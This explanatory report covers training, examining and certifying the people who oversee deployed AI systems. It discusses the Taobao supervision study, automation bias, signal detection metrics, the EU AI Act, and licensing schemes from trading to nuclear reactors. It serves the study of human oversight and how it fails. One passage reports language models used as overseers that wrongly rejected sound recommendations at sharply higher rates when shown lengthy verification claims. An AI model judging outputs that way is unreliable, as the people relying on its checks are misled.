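# Training and certifying the people who oversee deployed AI systems

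## What overseers of AI systems do and what a certificate says about them

An overseer of an AI system watches the system while it runs and may correct, override or stop it. For some people this is the whole job, and others do it alongside other work. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk, so the number of people with this duty will probably grow. Airline pilots and nuclear reactor operators also spend much of their working time watching automation, and they train on simulators and must pass examinations before they may work. It is much less clear whether similar training and examinations would help AI overseers, partly because few researchers have studied the job in a real workplace.

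### The job

In August 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba gave 302 customer service workers at Taobao, its online marketplace, an AI agent to supervise. An agent is a system that carries out a task of several steps on its own, in this case a whole conversation with a customer. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, compared these workers with 345 others who kept answering every chat themselves. Supervising was the smaller part of the work because under a tenth of all chats were standard enough for the agent. The workers handled the rest as before, with about three conversations open at a time.

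A supervisor monitors the agent's chats in a dedicated interface, where an algorithm flags those that seem likely to go wrong. The supervisor has to notice problems, whether or not the chat has been flagged, and diagnose them. The agent may lack information about the order or have misread the request, or the customer may be tired of talking to a machine. The supervisor then decides whether to wait or step in. On Taobao, supervisors intervene by taking over the chat and finishing it by hand. This handover requires them to work out quickly what the agent has already told the customer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same sequence as a loop in which people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and each intervention changes what there is to monitor next.

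The agent started 11,069 chats under supervision. The algorithm called in a worker in 4,879 of them because the request was beyond the agent, and in 954 because the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. Workers stepped in unprompted in 1,362, and the agent finished the remaining 3,874 alone. Wang and colleagues matched these chats with similar ones that human workers had handled from the start. When the worker was called in because the request was beyond the agent, customers rated the chat no differently from an all-human one, although it took 19 per cent longer. When the worker was called in because the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful, customers rated the chat 0.93 points lower on a five-point scale than an all-human one, and six more customers in a hundred came back within a week about the same problem. When workers stepped in unprompted, ratings were 0.52 points lower than for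 all-human chats.

Wang and colleagues explain the difference mainly by timing, since emotional flags tended to come late in a chat, when the customer was already angry, and workers then put in less effort. This is plausible, but nobody assigned chats at random to early or late takeover, and workers may have picked the ones that were easiest to save. If the explanation holds, overseers would benefit most from learning to notice early that a conversation is going badly, which a general course on language models would hardly cover.

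Knowledge is also only part of what an overseer needs. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the overseer must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, be in control of themselves (awake and sober, for instance), and want to do the job properly. A course can supply the knowledge and perhaps some of the motivation, but not a stop button or real-time authority, which is the power to intervene while the system is acting without first asking someone else.

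Real-time authority also distinguishes overseers from other people who keep AI systems in order. Gaube and colleagues contrast a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient with a designer who looks for a decline in the system's accuracy over many patients and retrains it, and with a compliance officer who enforces rules and contracts. An auditor who samples last month's chats or a manager who writes the company's AI policy may do more for safety in the long run than any supervisor on shift. But neither of them can stop a wrong refund while the agent is issuing it, and an examination for overseers would cover little of their work.

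### Why watching is hard

People tend to monitor a machine badly when it usually works. Automation researchers call this complacency. A complacent overseer checks an automated system less often than its real error rate warrants. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, point out that many definitions also require that a failure result, which is somewhat circular because the concept then includes the outcome it should explain. Comparing how often a person checks with how often they should check avoids this problem, but someone has to work out the right rate.

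The studies that Merritt and colleagues review found more complacency when the automation was very reliable and when the overseer had other tasks. In one study, reliability made no difference to people who only had to monitor. Both experts and novices are prone to complacency. Eye-tracking studies found that people who missed failures had looked less at the automated task, but moving that task to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem, so the cause seems to be how people divide their attention. Dividing it this way may be rational. A Taobao worker who has three open chats, and is paid per chat whether or not the AI agent handles it, has good reason to look mostly at the customers the agent isn't serving. Training may not be able to change this if workload and pay stay the same.

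Automation bias, which is closely related to complacency, is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or lack of output, despite other available evidence. A complacent supervisor has not looked at the chat, while one with automation bias has read three angry messages in a row and still waits because the algorithm has not raised a flag.

Overseers also need situation awareness, a grasp of what the system is doing, why, and what is likely to come next. People maintain it while they are acting but tend to lose it when they only watch, so they have to catch up when they start to intervene. Gaube and colleagues add that humans are poorly suited to long passive monitoring. Checking everything does not solve the problem either. Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to look for mistakes in an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, which is under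 15 seconds per answer. Many checked the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Software developers who work with AI coding agents have a similar problem. The agent asks permission before certain actions, and the developer approves or refuses. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. New users of Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, let it run without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), although The Decoder describes that rise as modest. Some of them may have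 stopped reading prompts and started watching for trouble, which could well be the better habit. To find out, one would have to know how many faulty actions they caught, which a count of approvals doesn't show.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with telling a signal from noise, to count the right and wrong decisions of people who check AI outputs. When an action is faulty, the overseer either stops it (a hit) or lets it through (a miss). Stopping a sound action is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of faulty actions the overseer stops, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound actions the overseer stops.

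Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 50 of them faulty (the numbers are invented), and there are two courses for its overseers. One course warns them about how often AI goes wrong, and the other gives them practice on this agent's typical faults.

| | Before any course | After the warnings | After the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| Misses | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms | 95 | 190 | 95 |
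| Sound actions let through | 855 | 760 | 855 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

The warnings and the practice raise the hit rate by the same amount, so a test that used only faulty actions would show no difference between the two courses. The warnings only lower the overseer's response threshold, which is the amount of evidence of a fault that a person needs before intervening. The practice improves sensitivity, which is how well a person tells faulty outputs from sound ones, whatever their readiness to object. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance along the normal curve. Before either course, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1.

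A lower threshold can be worthwhile. The overseer who heeded the warnings makes 95 more needless stops and catches five more faults, which may be worth it if the faults are wrong drug doses but probably isn't if they are late parcels. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, because an overseer who stopped nothing would judge 950 of 1,000 actions correctly, compared with 895 for the one who took no course.

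An overseer can wrongly reject more sound outputs while its rejection rate for faulty ones barely changes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and attached increasingly long accounts of how carefully an assistant had checked them. The models rejected 99.3 per cent of faulty recommendations with no account and 100 per cent with the most detailed one. In the most susceptible model, wrong rejections of sound recommendations rose from 58 to 96 per cent. A test containing only faulty cases would have missed that rise. These overseers were AI models, and people might react differently.

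The method works only if the correct answers are known. Langer, Baum and Schlicker note that for unfair outputs, someone must first choose a standard of fairness, because without one nobody can tell a hit from a false alarm. Examiners of overseers face the same problem when competent people disagree about what the system should have done.

### From a standard to a certificate

Training is meant to change what a person can do, and transfer is the part of the improvement that shows up in the real job. A certificate is an organisation's statement that a person has met a set standard of competence, and it may or may not require a course. A licence is permission that the law requires before a person may do a job, as with driving. Accreditation applies to organisations, and means that a higher body has checked that a certifying body or training programme is competent and impartial.

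A certificate depends on the work of several people and organisations. Someone writes the standard, which for the Taobao workers might include detecting a customer's frustration before the algorithm does. Someone teaches to that standard, and an examiner sets and marks a test. The certifying body issues certificates to those who pass and should be able to withdraw them later. An accreditation body may inspect the certifying body. The deployer, which is the organisation that uses the AI system and usually employs the overseer, relies on the result.

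The chain does not require different organisations to fill these roles. The developer, the organisation that builds the system, probably knows its faults better than anyone, so it is the natural choice to write both the standard and the course. But it also wants to sell the system, and a standard that few people could meet would make the system expensive to staff.

A certificate's value depends on the test behind it. A valid test is based on an analysis of the job and predicts how well people will do it. The analysis involves observing overseers at work and recording what they do, how often they do it, and how much harm follows when they do it badly. The test can then cover each task in proportion to its frequency and potential harm. Checking whether the test predicts performance requires comparing scores with later results at work, which is hard because people who fail usually never do the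 job.

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of testing whether oversight works. One is a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has been told about the tendency to overtrust AI. In the other, overseers monitor a system for a set time while observers record whether the overseers detect the bad outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly. The live test is much closer to the job and fits better with the view of the EU's data-protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) that oversight is effective when it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes.

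Real faults may be too rare to fill an examination, so the examiner needs staged failures, which are errors inserted deliberately to test whether the overseer catches them. The obvious place to stage them is a job-tailored simulator, a training system that reproduces the interface, procedures and failures of the overseer's own job. Even then, a candidate who catches eight out of ten staged failures could have a true hit rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent, based on a 95 per cent confidence interval.

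A questionnaire would be far cheaper. Merritt and colleagues wrote one on attitudes to automation and tried it on 475 people online. Answers about monitoring correlated at −0.42 with the complacency the same people reported for imagined situations. The researchers rightly call this evidence preliminary, because what people expect to do is a weak guide to what they do on a busy shift.

### Two questions and three positions

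Do training and certification together make overseers better at their work, especially when the training uses simulators tailored to the job? Can a certifying body stay independent when the developers concerned pay for it or supply its staff? People who think about how to secure competent oversight tend towards one of three answers, and they differ in how much they expect of a certificate.

Some would license AI overseers as governments license reactor operators, requiring each person to pass an examination before overseeing a system. Others would leave competence to the deployer, who knows the system and the staff and can change the training as soon as the system changes. A third group would rely little on human overseers and redesign the system to be safe without them. They argue that adding a person tends to make AI-based decisions less accurate, which is how In-Mind's *Human oversight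 of AI* summarizes the research, and can create what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control.

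## Laws and official schemes that set competence requirements

Laws and official schemes differ most in who decides whether a person is competent. Existing law on AI overseers largely leaves that decision to the deployer. The EU's AI Act requires deployers to appoint competent people, but it does not define competence or name anyone to test it. At the other extreme, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses most reactor operators individually, and only after an examination. The rules for algorithmic trading, driverless vehicles and remote-controlled ships lie in between.

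### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. Under *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. High-risk systems include software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, and AI that serves as a safety component of a medical device. The developer must also supply the system in a way that enables overseers, so far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

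- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar

The developer has to make these abilities possible, but no overseer has to prove they have them. Training could plausibly help with the first three, while the last two also depend on the interface and on having authority to act in real time. The second ability is modest, because someone who has read a one-page warning about automation bias is arguably aware of it, even if the warning didn't improve their sensitivity.

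Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public square. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The law still does not specify the training. Police, border and asylum authorities may skip the second check where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

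*Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources as they see fit. Of the four conditions that Faas and colleagues adopt, this wording covers knowledge and the power to intervene but leaves out motivation, while "support" might include shifts short enough to keep people alert. The duty is vague, but a deployer that ignores it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

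Neither article mentions a certificate, an examination or a minimum amount of training. A deployer could use either certificates or its own training records as evidence that its overseers are competent. An inspector who doubted those records would have to work out what competence the particular system requires, with little guidance from the articles.

Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, delayed both. For systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment and credit scoring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the new dates fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. However, developers and deployers of systems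 meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, whether or not the design changes.

Some overseers will remain outside Article 26. The amending law moved machinery into a group of products, already including motor vehicles, that most of the AI Act does not govern directly. The Commission must write the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, into the machinery rules by August 2028, but it does not have to carry over Article 26. European AI law may therefore require a stop button for a factory worker who watches an AI-controlled press without requiring the employer to make sure the worker is competent to use it. Other laws, such as those on workplace safety, may fill part of this gap.

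Article 4, on AI literacy, already applies to every deployer, so it covers the many overseers who work with systems that are not high-risk. For example, a customer service agent like Taobao's is not on the list of sensitive uses, so if Alibaba ran it in Europe, Article 4 would probably be the only one of the three articles to cover its supervisors.

Lawmakers have recently weakened Article 4. The law firm Osborne Clarke compares the old and new texts in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Developers and deployers used to have to take measures to ensure, as best they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The new version took effect on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*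 (2026), which describes it as an obligation of means, meaning that an organisation must make an effort but does not have to reach a result.

The Commission had wanted to go further and remove the direct duty on companies, but the European Parliament rejected this in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The stated reason for loosening the duty was that strict literacy requirements did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms in particular. That argument is reasonable for a shop that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but less convincing for people who supervise an agent with access to customers' money. The amended article treats both the same, apart from a general instruction to consider the context.

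The Commission has said that organisations need no certificate to comply with Article 4. Its answers to common questions appear in *Article 4*, a page by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA. Organisations can keep an internal record of their training and do not have to measure what employees know. The Commission gave these answers under the old, stricter wording of Article 4, so the new wording is very unlikely to require more. It also warned that asking staff to read the instructions for use may not be enough, and that Article 26 calls for further training of people who handle high-risk systems.

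Enforcement of Article 4 may be light. National regulators were due to start enforcing it on 3 August 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *Five takeaways from the EU Commission's AI literacy Q&As*. The firm also reports an Irish regulator's remark that a failure on literacy would probably affect the size of a penalty for another breach rather than lead to a separate case.

A technical standard could add more detail. Developers who follow a European standard that the Commission has endorsed for the AI Act are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August, and it was open for public comment until 7 October. The draft divides oversight into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the fact. It also covers overload, how quickly an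 overseer has to react, and what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible.

The three parts of the draft that concern competence cover awareness of automation bias and testing for it, training material for overseers, and competency requirements for people who check biometric matches. The part on biometric matches is short, and the contents list has no equivalent for other overseers and no heading on certificates or examinations. The clause on testing for automation bias could go further than Article 14, which requires only awareness. But DIN describes the standard as intended mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so a developer would probably test whether its interface leads a sample of users to over-rely on the system. That would be useful, but it would not show whether an individual overseer is competent.

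European standard-setters sometimes write competence standards for individuals. CEN-CENELEC's *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), another draft, sets out an AI ethicist's tasks, the competences they require and how to demonstrate those competences. But AI ethicists advise an organisation on governance and do not watch a running system. The next official statement on overseers' competence may come from the Commission, which must issue guidelines on applying the AI Act. Parliament and Council have now added Article 26 to the subjects the guidelines must cover.

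### Algorithmic trading

Trading firms have long used algorithms that send orders to an exchange without human approval. A faulty algorithm can lose a great deal of money within minutes, so monitoring one is more like overseeing an AI system than most jobs are. UK rules require firms to monitor such trading in real time and to have a kill function that immediately cancels outstanding orders. The rules also require some of the people responsible to hold a certificate.

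The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires a certificate for anyone who approves the deployment of a trading algorithm, an amendment to one, or a combination of several. The requirement also covers anyone who decides whether an algorithm complies with the firm's obligations, or who has significant responsibility for managing the monitoring of its compliance. The obligations include the rules of each trading venue, and the monitoring includes validation and stress testing. The requirement applies whether the firm wrote the algorithm or bought it. Using an existing algorithm on a new venue also counts as a deployment, which is a sensible precaution because software that works well in one market may not in another.

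When several people at different levels of seniority sign off the same decision, the FCA normally treats only the most senior as having taken it. If the firm's procedures do not require that person to review the decision in detail, the junior person counts as well. This makes it harder for a firm to certify only a director who approves decisions without examining them and leave the engineer who judged the algorithm unassessed. AI deployers with several layers of approval could adopt the rule with little change.

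The algorithmic trading function covers managing the monitoring, so it may not cover the person who watches the screen. That person may still need a certificate as a proprietary trader (someone who trades with the firm's own money) if the work could seriously harm the firm or its customers. The FCA exempts client-facing jobs in dealing and investment management that require no significant discretion, judgement or technical skill, and its guidance says this is likely to exclude a role that is "simple or largely automated" from the scheme. An overseer with real authority to override a system exercises judgement, but a firm could describe the same job as a routine response to alerts.

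The employer issues the certificate, which lasts twelve months. At least once a year, it must assess whether the person is fit and proper for the work, including whether they are competent. Nobody outside the firm sets an examination for the algorithmic trading function. Many trading firms write their own algorithms, so one company may be the developer, deployer, trainer and certifying body. The firm has a reason to certify carefully, because it loses its own money when an incompetent person approves a bad algorithm, but that incentive is weaker when the losses fall on other traders or the market as a whole.

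In August 2025 the FCA published a review of algorithmic trading controls at ten firms that trade on their own account. It found stronger controls than in its 2018 review, but also uneven technical knowledge among compliance staff, some of whom were poorly placed to challenge the people who build and run the algorithms. This suggests that years of certification by employers had not closed every gap in technical competence. However, the review did not compare certified staff with uncertified staff, so it cannot show whether certification improves competence.

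The United States uses an external examination instead. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body for brokers, requires anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic trading strategy in shares to register as a securities trader. The same rule covers anyone who supervises or directs that work from day to day. To register, they must pass the Series 57 examination, which has 50 scored multiple-choice questions, lasts an hour and three-quarters and has a pass mark of 70 per cent. Candidates also take a general examination on the securities industry.

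An outside examiner makes it harder for a firm to pass its own staff without properly testing them. But 41 of the 50 questions on the Series 57 exam cover trading activities and the rules that govern them, and the other nine cover records, trade reporting and settlement. Candidates do not watch an algorithm go wrong or decide when to stop it. Someone could know every rule on short selling and still take ten minutes to notice that the software is buying high and selling low. Passing the exam probably shows that a person knows what an algorithm may lawfully do, but the exam does not measure sensitivity or response threshold.

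### Driverless vehicles and remote-controlled ships

A 2021 amendment to Germany's Road Traffic Act created the role of technical supervisor for driverless vehicles. The supervisor is a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle during operation and approve driving manoeuvres, but does not steer it. When the vehicle meets an obstacle it cannot pass within its normal rules, it stops and proposes a manoeuvre, which the supervisor evaluates and then approves or refuses. The supervisor must also deactivate the vehicle without delay when it signals that this is necessary, and must contact the passengers if it comes to a halt in a safe state.

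The 2022 ordinance that put the law into practice required a technical supervisor to have a driving licence and either an engineering degree or a state-certified technician's qualification, in a field such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering. The manufacturer must offer training on how the vehicle works and on the supervisor's tasks. An engineering background may help someone understand a fault report, but it is less obviously useful for judging from a camera image whether a bus can safely cross a solid line to pass a delivery van. An experienced bus driver might do that better. Requiring a degree is easy to enforce, but lawmakers would have needed a job analysis to show that it selects the right people.

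California's 2018 regulation on testing vehicles without a driver on board required a remote operator who monitored the vehicle, could communicate with any passengers and held the right class of driving licence. The manufacturer had to run a training programme and certify to the Department of Motor Vehicles that each remote operator had completed training sufficient for the job, but the department did not examine the operators itself.

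In 2025 the department proposed to distinguish remote drivers, who perform the driving task from a distance, from remote assistants, who give information or advice to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. The distinction is useful for AI overseers more generally because the two jobs require different skills. A remote driver has to steer and brake despite a delay in the video link, so a conventional driving test covers part of the work. A remote assistant mainly has to understand an unfamiliar scene quickly when a vehicle asks for help. The Taobao supervisors do both kinds of work when they diagnose a chat and then take it over.

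In shipping, a private scheme came before any international licence. The international convention on training and certifying seafarers was written for people who serve on board, so it is a poor fit for someone who controls a ship from an office. In 2021 DNV, a Norwegian company that classifies ships and certifies equipment, published a competence standard setting out what operators of remote control centres should know and be able to do, along with a recommended practice for assessing and certifying them. DNV cannot require anyone to hold a certificate, although a flag state (the country where a ship is registered) could choose to rely on the scheme. It is one of the few schemes written specifically for people who supervise from a distance.

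### Reactor operators

The NRC's licensing rules for today's large reactors, in Part 55 of its regulations, are the most complete scheme of the group. They owe much to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, after which Congress told the NRC to set requirements for simulator training and operator examinations. A reactor operator works the controls, and a senior operator directs the work of others. Both need a personal NRC licence, valid only for the plant or plants it names.

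The NRC's systems approach to training has five steps. The plant owner analyses the job, derives learning objectives from the analysis, designs and delivers training to meet them, and tests whether trainees have mastered them. The owner then evaluates how trained people perform at work and uses the results to revise the training. This last step checks whether people apply their training on the job, and neither the AI Act nor the Series 57 has anything like it.

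The examination also draws on job analysis. NRC catalogues list the knowledge and abilities that operators of each reactor type need, and people with experience of the work have rated each item's importance from one to five. Examiners generally sample from items rated 2.5 or higher, which makes it harder to fill a test with questions chosen because they are easy to write. Nobody has compiled a comparable catalogue for AI overseers.

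Before applying, a candidate completes the plant's own training programme. It includes at least five significant manipulations of the controls that change the reactor's power or reactivity (how readily the chain reaction speeds up or slows down). Candidates may do these on the plant itself or on a suitable simulator. The owner then certifies to the NRC that the candidate has finished the programme and that the plant needs the person's services.

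The written examination for operators has 75 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 80 per cent. Senior operators answer another 25. The plant's staff usually write the questions, and the NRC reviews and approves them. People who have seen the questions may not teach the candidates who will take that examination. This arrangement uses the owner's knowledge of the plant, but the owner does not set the standard alone. An AI certifying body could work with a developer in much the same way.

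The operating test has two parts. In the walk-through, the candidate performs single tasks, or explains and simulates them if performing them would disturb the plant. In the simulator part, candidates work as a crew while examiners introduce staged failures, such as a faulty instrument, then a broken pump, then a major accident. The examiners rate how each candidate diagnoses events, follows procedures, handles the controls and communicates. This lets them see how people act under pressure, which a multiple-choice exam cannot show. However, candidates in a simulator know that something will soon go wrong, while an operator on an uneventful night shift does not, so a pass is better evidence that someone can respond to a failure than that they will keep looking for one. The same limitation applies to testing people who oversee AI systems.

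A licence lasts six years, but the holder has to requalify throughout. Operators take an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination in each training cycle, which can last up to 24 months. They must also work a minimum number of shifts each quarter, so they cannot return to the controls after a long absence without refresher work.

### The 2026 rule for new reactor designs

In 2026 the NRC added Part 53, an alternative set of rules meant to suit many kinds of reactor. On the first of its two tracks for operators, they still hold individual licences, and the procedure resembles the older one. *Training, examination, and proficiency program*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), requires the owner to submit each initial examination to the NRC for approval in advance. The NRC then gives the examination or lets the owner give it, and reviews the graded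 papers before deciding on a licence. Operators take requalification examinations at least every 24 months. If an operator fails or misses one, the owner must remove them from licensed duties until they have finished any remedial training and passed a retake.

The other track is for what the NRC calls self-reliant-mitigation facilities, which need less human action to stay safe. Their staff are "generally licensed", which means the licence comes with the job and the NRC does not issue one to each person. The plant owner trains and examines them. *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs*, in the eCFR, requires the owner to get NRC approval for the training and examination programmes before using them, and requires the examinations to be valid and reliable. The owner does not have to submit each examination for approval, but must give an NRC representative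 the opportunity to attend.

Other requirements are lighter too. The owner's programme must specify an "appropriate" interval between requalification examinations, with no fixed maximum. The owner may waive an examination if its approved programme allows this. On the individual track, only the NRC can waive an initial examination, and it requires proof of the applicant's recent experience at a comparable plant, safe past performance and current qualifications.

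The NRC still keeps more control than the FCA has over certificates for algorithmic trading. Owners must keep copies of the examinations, each person's answers and the grading for as long as that person works at the plant, so an inspector can check whether a pass was deserved. They must also remove from duty any operator who fails or misses a requalification examination, as on the individual track. Cheating rules apply to owners as well as candidates. Under the eCFR text, an examination is compromised if any activity, intentional or not, affected its consistent administration or would have done so if undetected. A training manager who carelessly rehearses next week's scenario with a candidate has therefore broken the rule.

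Both tracks have the same standard for simulators. A simulator must be broad and realistic enough for people to acquire and demonstrate the skills they need. Its physics must match the reactor's most recent fuel load, or the planned first load if the plant has not started up. Trainees must be able to complete significant control manipulations without departing from the plant's procedures or the planned scenario. Owners must keep testing the simulator for as long as they use it, and promptly correct any discrepancy or justify leaving it. On the individual track, the eCFR text requires them to make the results of any uncorrected test failure available to the NRC by the time exam preparations begin.

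The fuel-load requirement is probably the most useful of these for AI. A reactor behaves somewhat differently after refuelling, so operators should practise on the reactor they will run. The equivalent for an AI overseer would be a simulator that contains the current version of the model, with the same instructions and tools as in live work. Large reactors refuel every year and a half to two years, while a developer may update an AI model several times in that time. The simulator would therefore need updating much more often, though each update might cost less because the deployer can run a copy of the real system instead of modelling it.

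Part 53 does not always require a simulator. Operators with a general licence may practise on the plant's own controls, and a simulation facility may use parts of the real plant. This is reasonable for a small reactor that tolerates mistakes. Live practice is less suitable for people who oversee AI systems if errors reach customers or patients, and a deployer cannot rely on rare faults occurring during training.

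The NRC's lighter track reflects the view that a regulator should spend its effort where human error does the most harm. That reasoning could also support letting AI deployers examine their own overseers. But to use the lighter track, an applicant must first make a safety case showing the NRC that the design needs little from its operators, and few AI deployers could show that their system stays safe when the overseer does nothing. The AI Act's lawmakers required a means of overriding high-risk systems because they expected that people would sometimes need it.

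### The requirements compared

In the table, "removed" means the employer must take the person off the relevant duties until they requalify. DNV's scheme is not listed because it is voluntary.

| Rules | Who must be qualified | Who trains | Who examines | Simulator required? | When the qualification lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Overseers of high-risk AI systems | Deployer decides | Nobody | No | No set date |
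| UK algorithmic trading function | People who approve trading algorithms, decide on their compliance or manage its monitoring | Employer decides | Employer assesses competence | No | After 12 months, unless the employer renews it |
| US Series 57 | Designers of share-trading algorithms and their day-to-day supervisors | Candidate or employer decides | FINRA | No | Usually two years after leaving the industry |
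| Germany, 2022 ordinance | Technical supervisors of driverless vehicles | Manufacturer offers training | University or technical school, for the entry qualification | No | No set date, but the driving licence must remain valid |
| California, 2018 testing regulation | Remote operators | Manufacturer | Manufacturer certifies that training is complete | No | No set date, but the driving licence must remain valid |
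| US reactors, Part 55 | Operators and senior operators | Plant owner | NRC, often with questions written by the plant's staff | Yes, in practice | After six years; removed after failing requalification |
| US reactors, Part 53, individual licence | Operators and senior operators | Plant owner | NRC, or plant owner with an NRC-approved examination | Not always; any simulator must meet NRC criteria | Removed after failing or missing an examination, due at least every 24 months |
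| US reactors, Part 53, general licence | Operators of reactors that need less human action | Plant owner | Plant owner, under an NRC-approved programme | No, practice on the plant itself also counts | Removed after failing or missing an examination, at intervals set in the programme |

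## Experiments on teaching people to catch AI errors

The rules for reactor operators and AI deployers are based on the assumption that trained people catch more of a machine's errors than untrained people do. Few experiments have tested this, and most used students and simple simulations rather than working overseers and modern AI. Training helped in some of them, and how much it helped depended on what the trainees had practised and which errors the researchers counted.

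An overseer makes a commission error by following wrong advice from the system, and an omission error by missing a problem because the system raised no alarm. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had people monitor automated devices alone or in two-person crews, and varied the instructions. Training specifically about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Crews were as likely as individuals to make either kind of error.

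The two errors may differ because advice on a screen reminds people of the warning, and they get no such reminder when the system gives no advice. A lecture on automation bias might therefore help the Taobao supervisors question the algorithm's flags but not find the chats it failed to flag. The result for crews also casts a little doubt on the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a face-recognition match, although the Act requires them to do so separately.

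*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is fair if "prevent" means "eliminate", but it is too pessimistic as a summary of what Skitka and colleagues found, or of the experiments that Manzey's own laboratory in Berlin was running at about that time.

### Warnings compared with experience

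The Berlin experiments tested whether it is enough to tell trainees that an automated aid can fail, or whether they need to see it fail while using it. For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) recruited 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, which mostly ran itself. When something broke, the aid raised an alarm, offered a diagnosis and listed repair steps. Participants could check the aid against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading took a mouse click and vanished after ten seconds, and they had two smaller tasks to do at the same time.

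All participants first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. In the second session, the researchers told them that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then worked perfectly throughout training. For the other half, it missed two of ten faults, and the experimenter told them after each stretch of practice how well they had detected the faults. Both groups then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

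When the aid overlooked its first fault, 80 per cent of the participants who had only heard the warning failed to notice in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had met such failures in training. The groups were tiny, so this was roughly eight people in ten and two in eleven. By the second overlooked fault the gap had almost closed, at 22 and 18 per cent. Presumably the warned group had learned from the first miss what the other group had learned in training. This is still a good argument for letting trainees experience failures, because it is much better for an overseer's first miss to happen in a classroom than while supervising an AI agent that orders drugs.

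The training did not reduce commission errors. At the end, 74 per cent of participants accepted the wrong diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. On the earlier faults, both groups had looked at about 60 per cent of the readings needed to verify the aid's output.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory that gave trainees wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. These trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only heard a warning, but they did not check the system any more often while the aid was quiet. People apparently learn to distrust the function they saw fail and, reasonably, go on trusting the others. Training designers would therefore need to stage every important type of failure. An AI customer service agent could have many, such as misreading an order, inventing a returns policy or failing to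 call for help, and the next version of the model might fail in ways that nobody has listed.

The comparison also bears on Article 14 of the AI Act, which has the modest aim of keeping overseers aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should stop at awareness, since the design of the system and the organisation around it also contribute to the bias. All the Berlin participants were told that the aid could fail, but most of those who were told nothing more still missed the first fault.

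### Checking more without erring less

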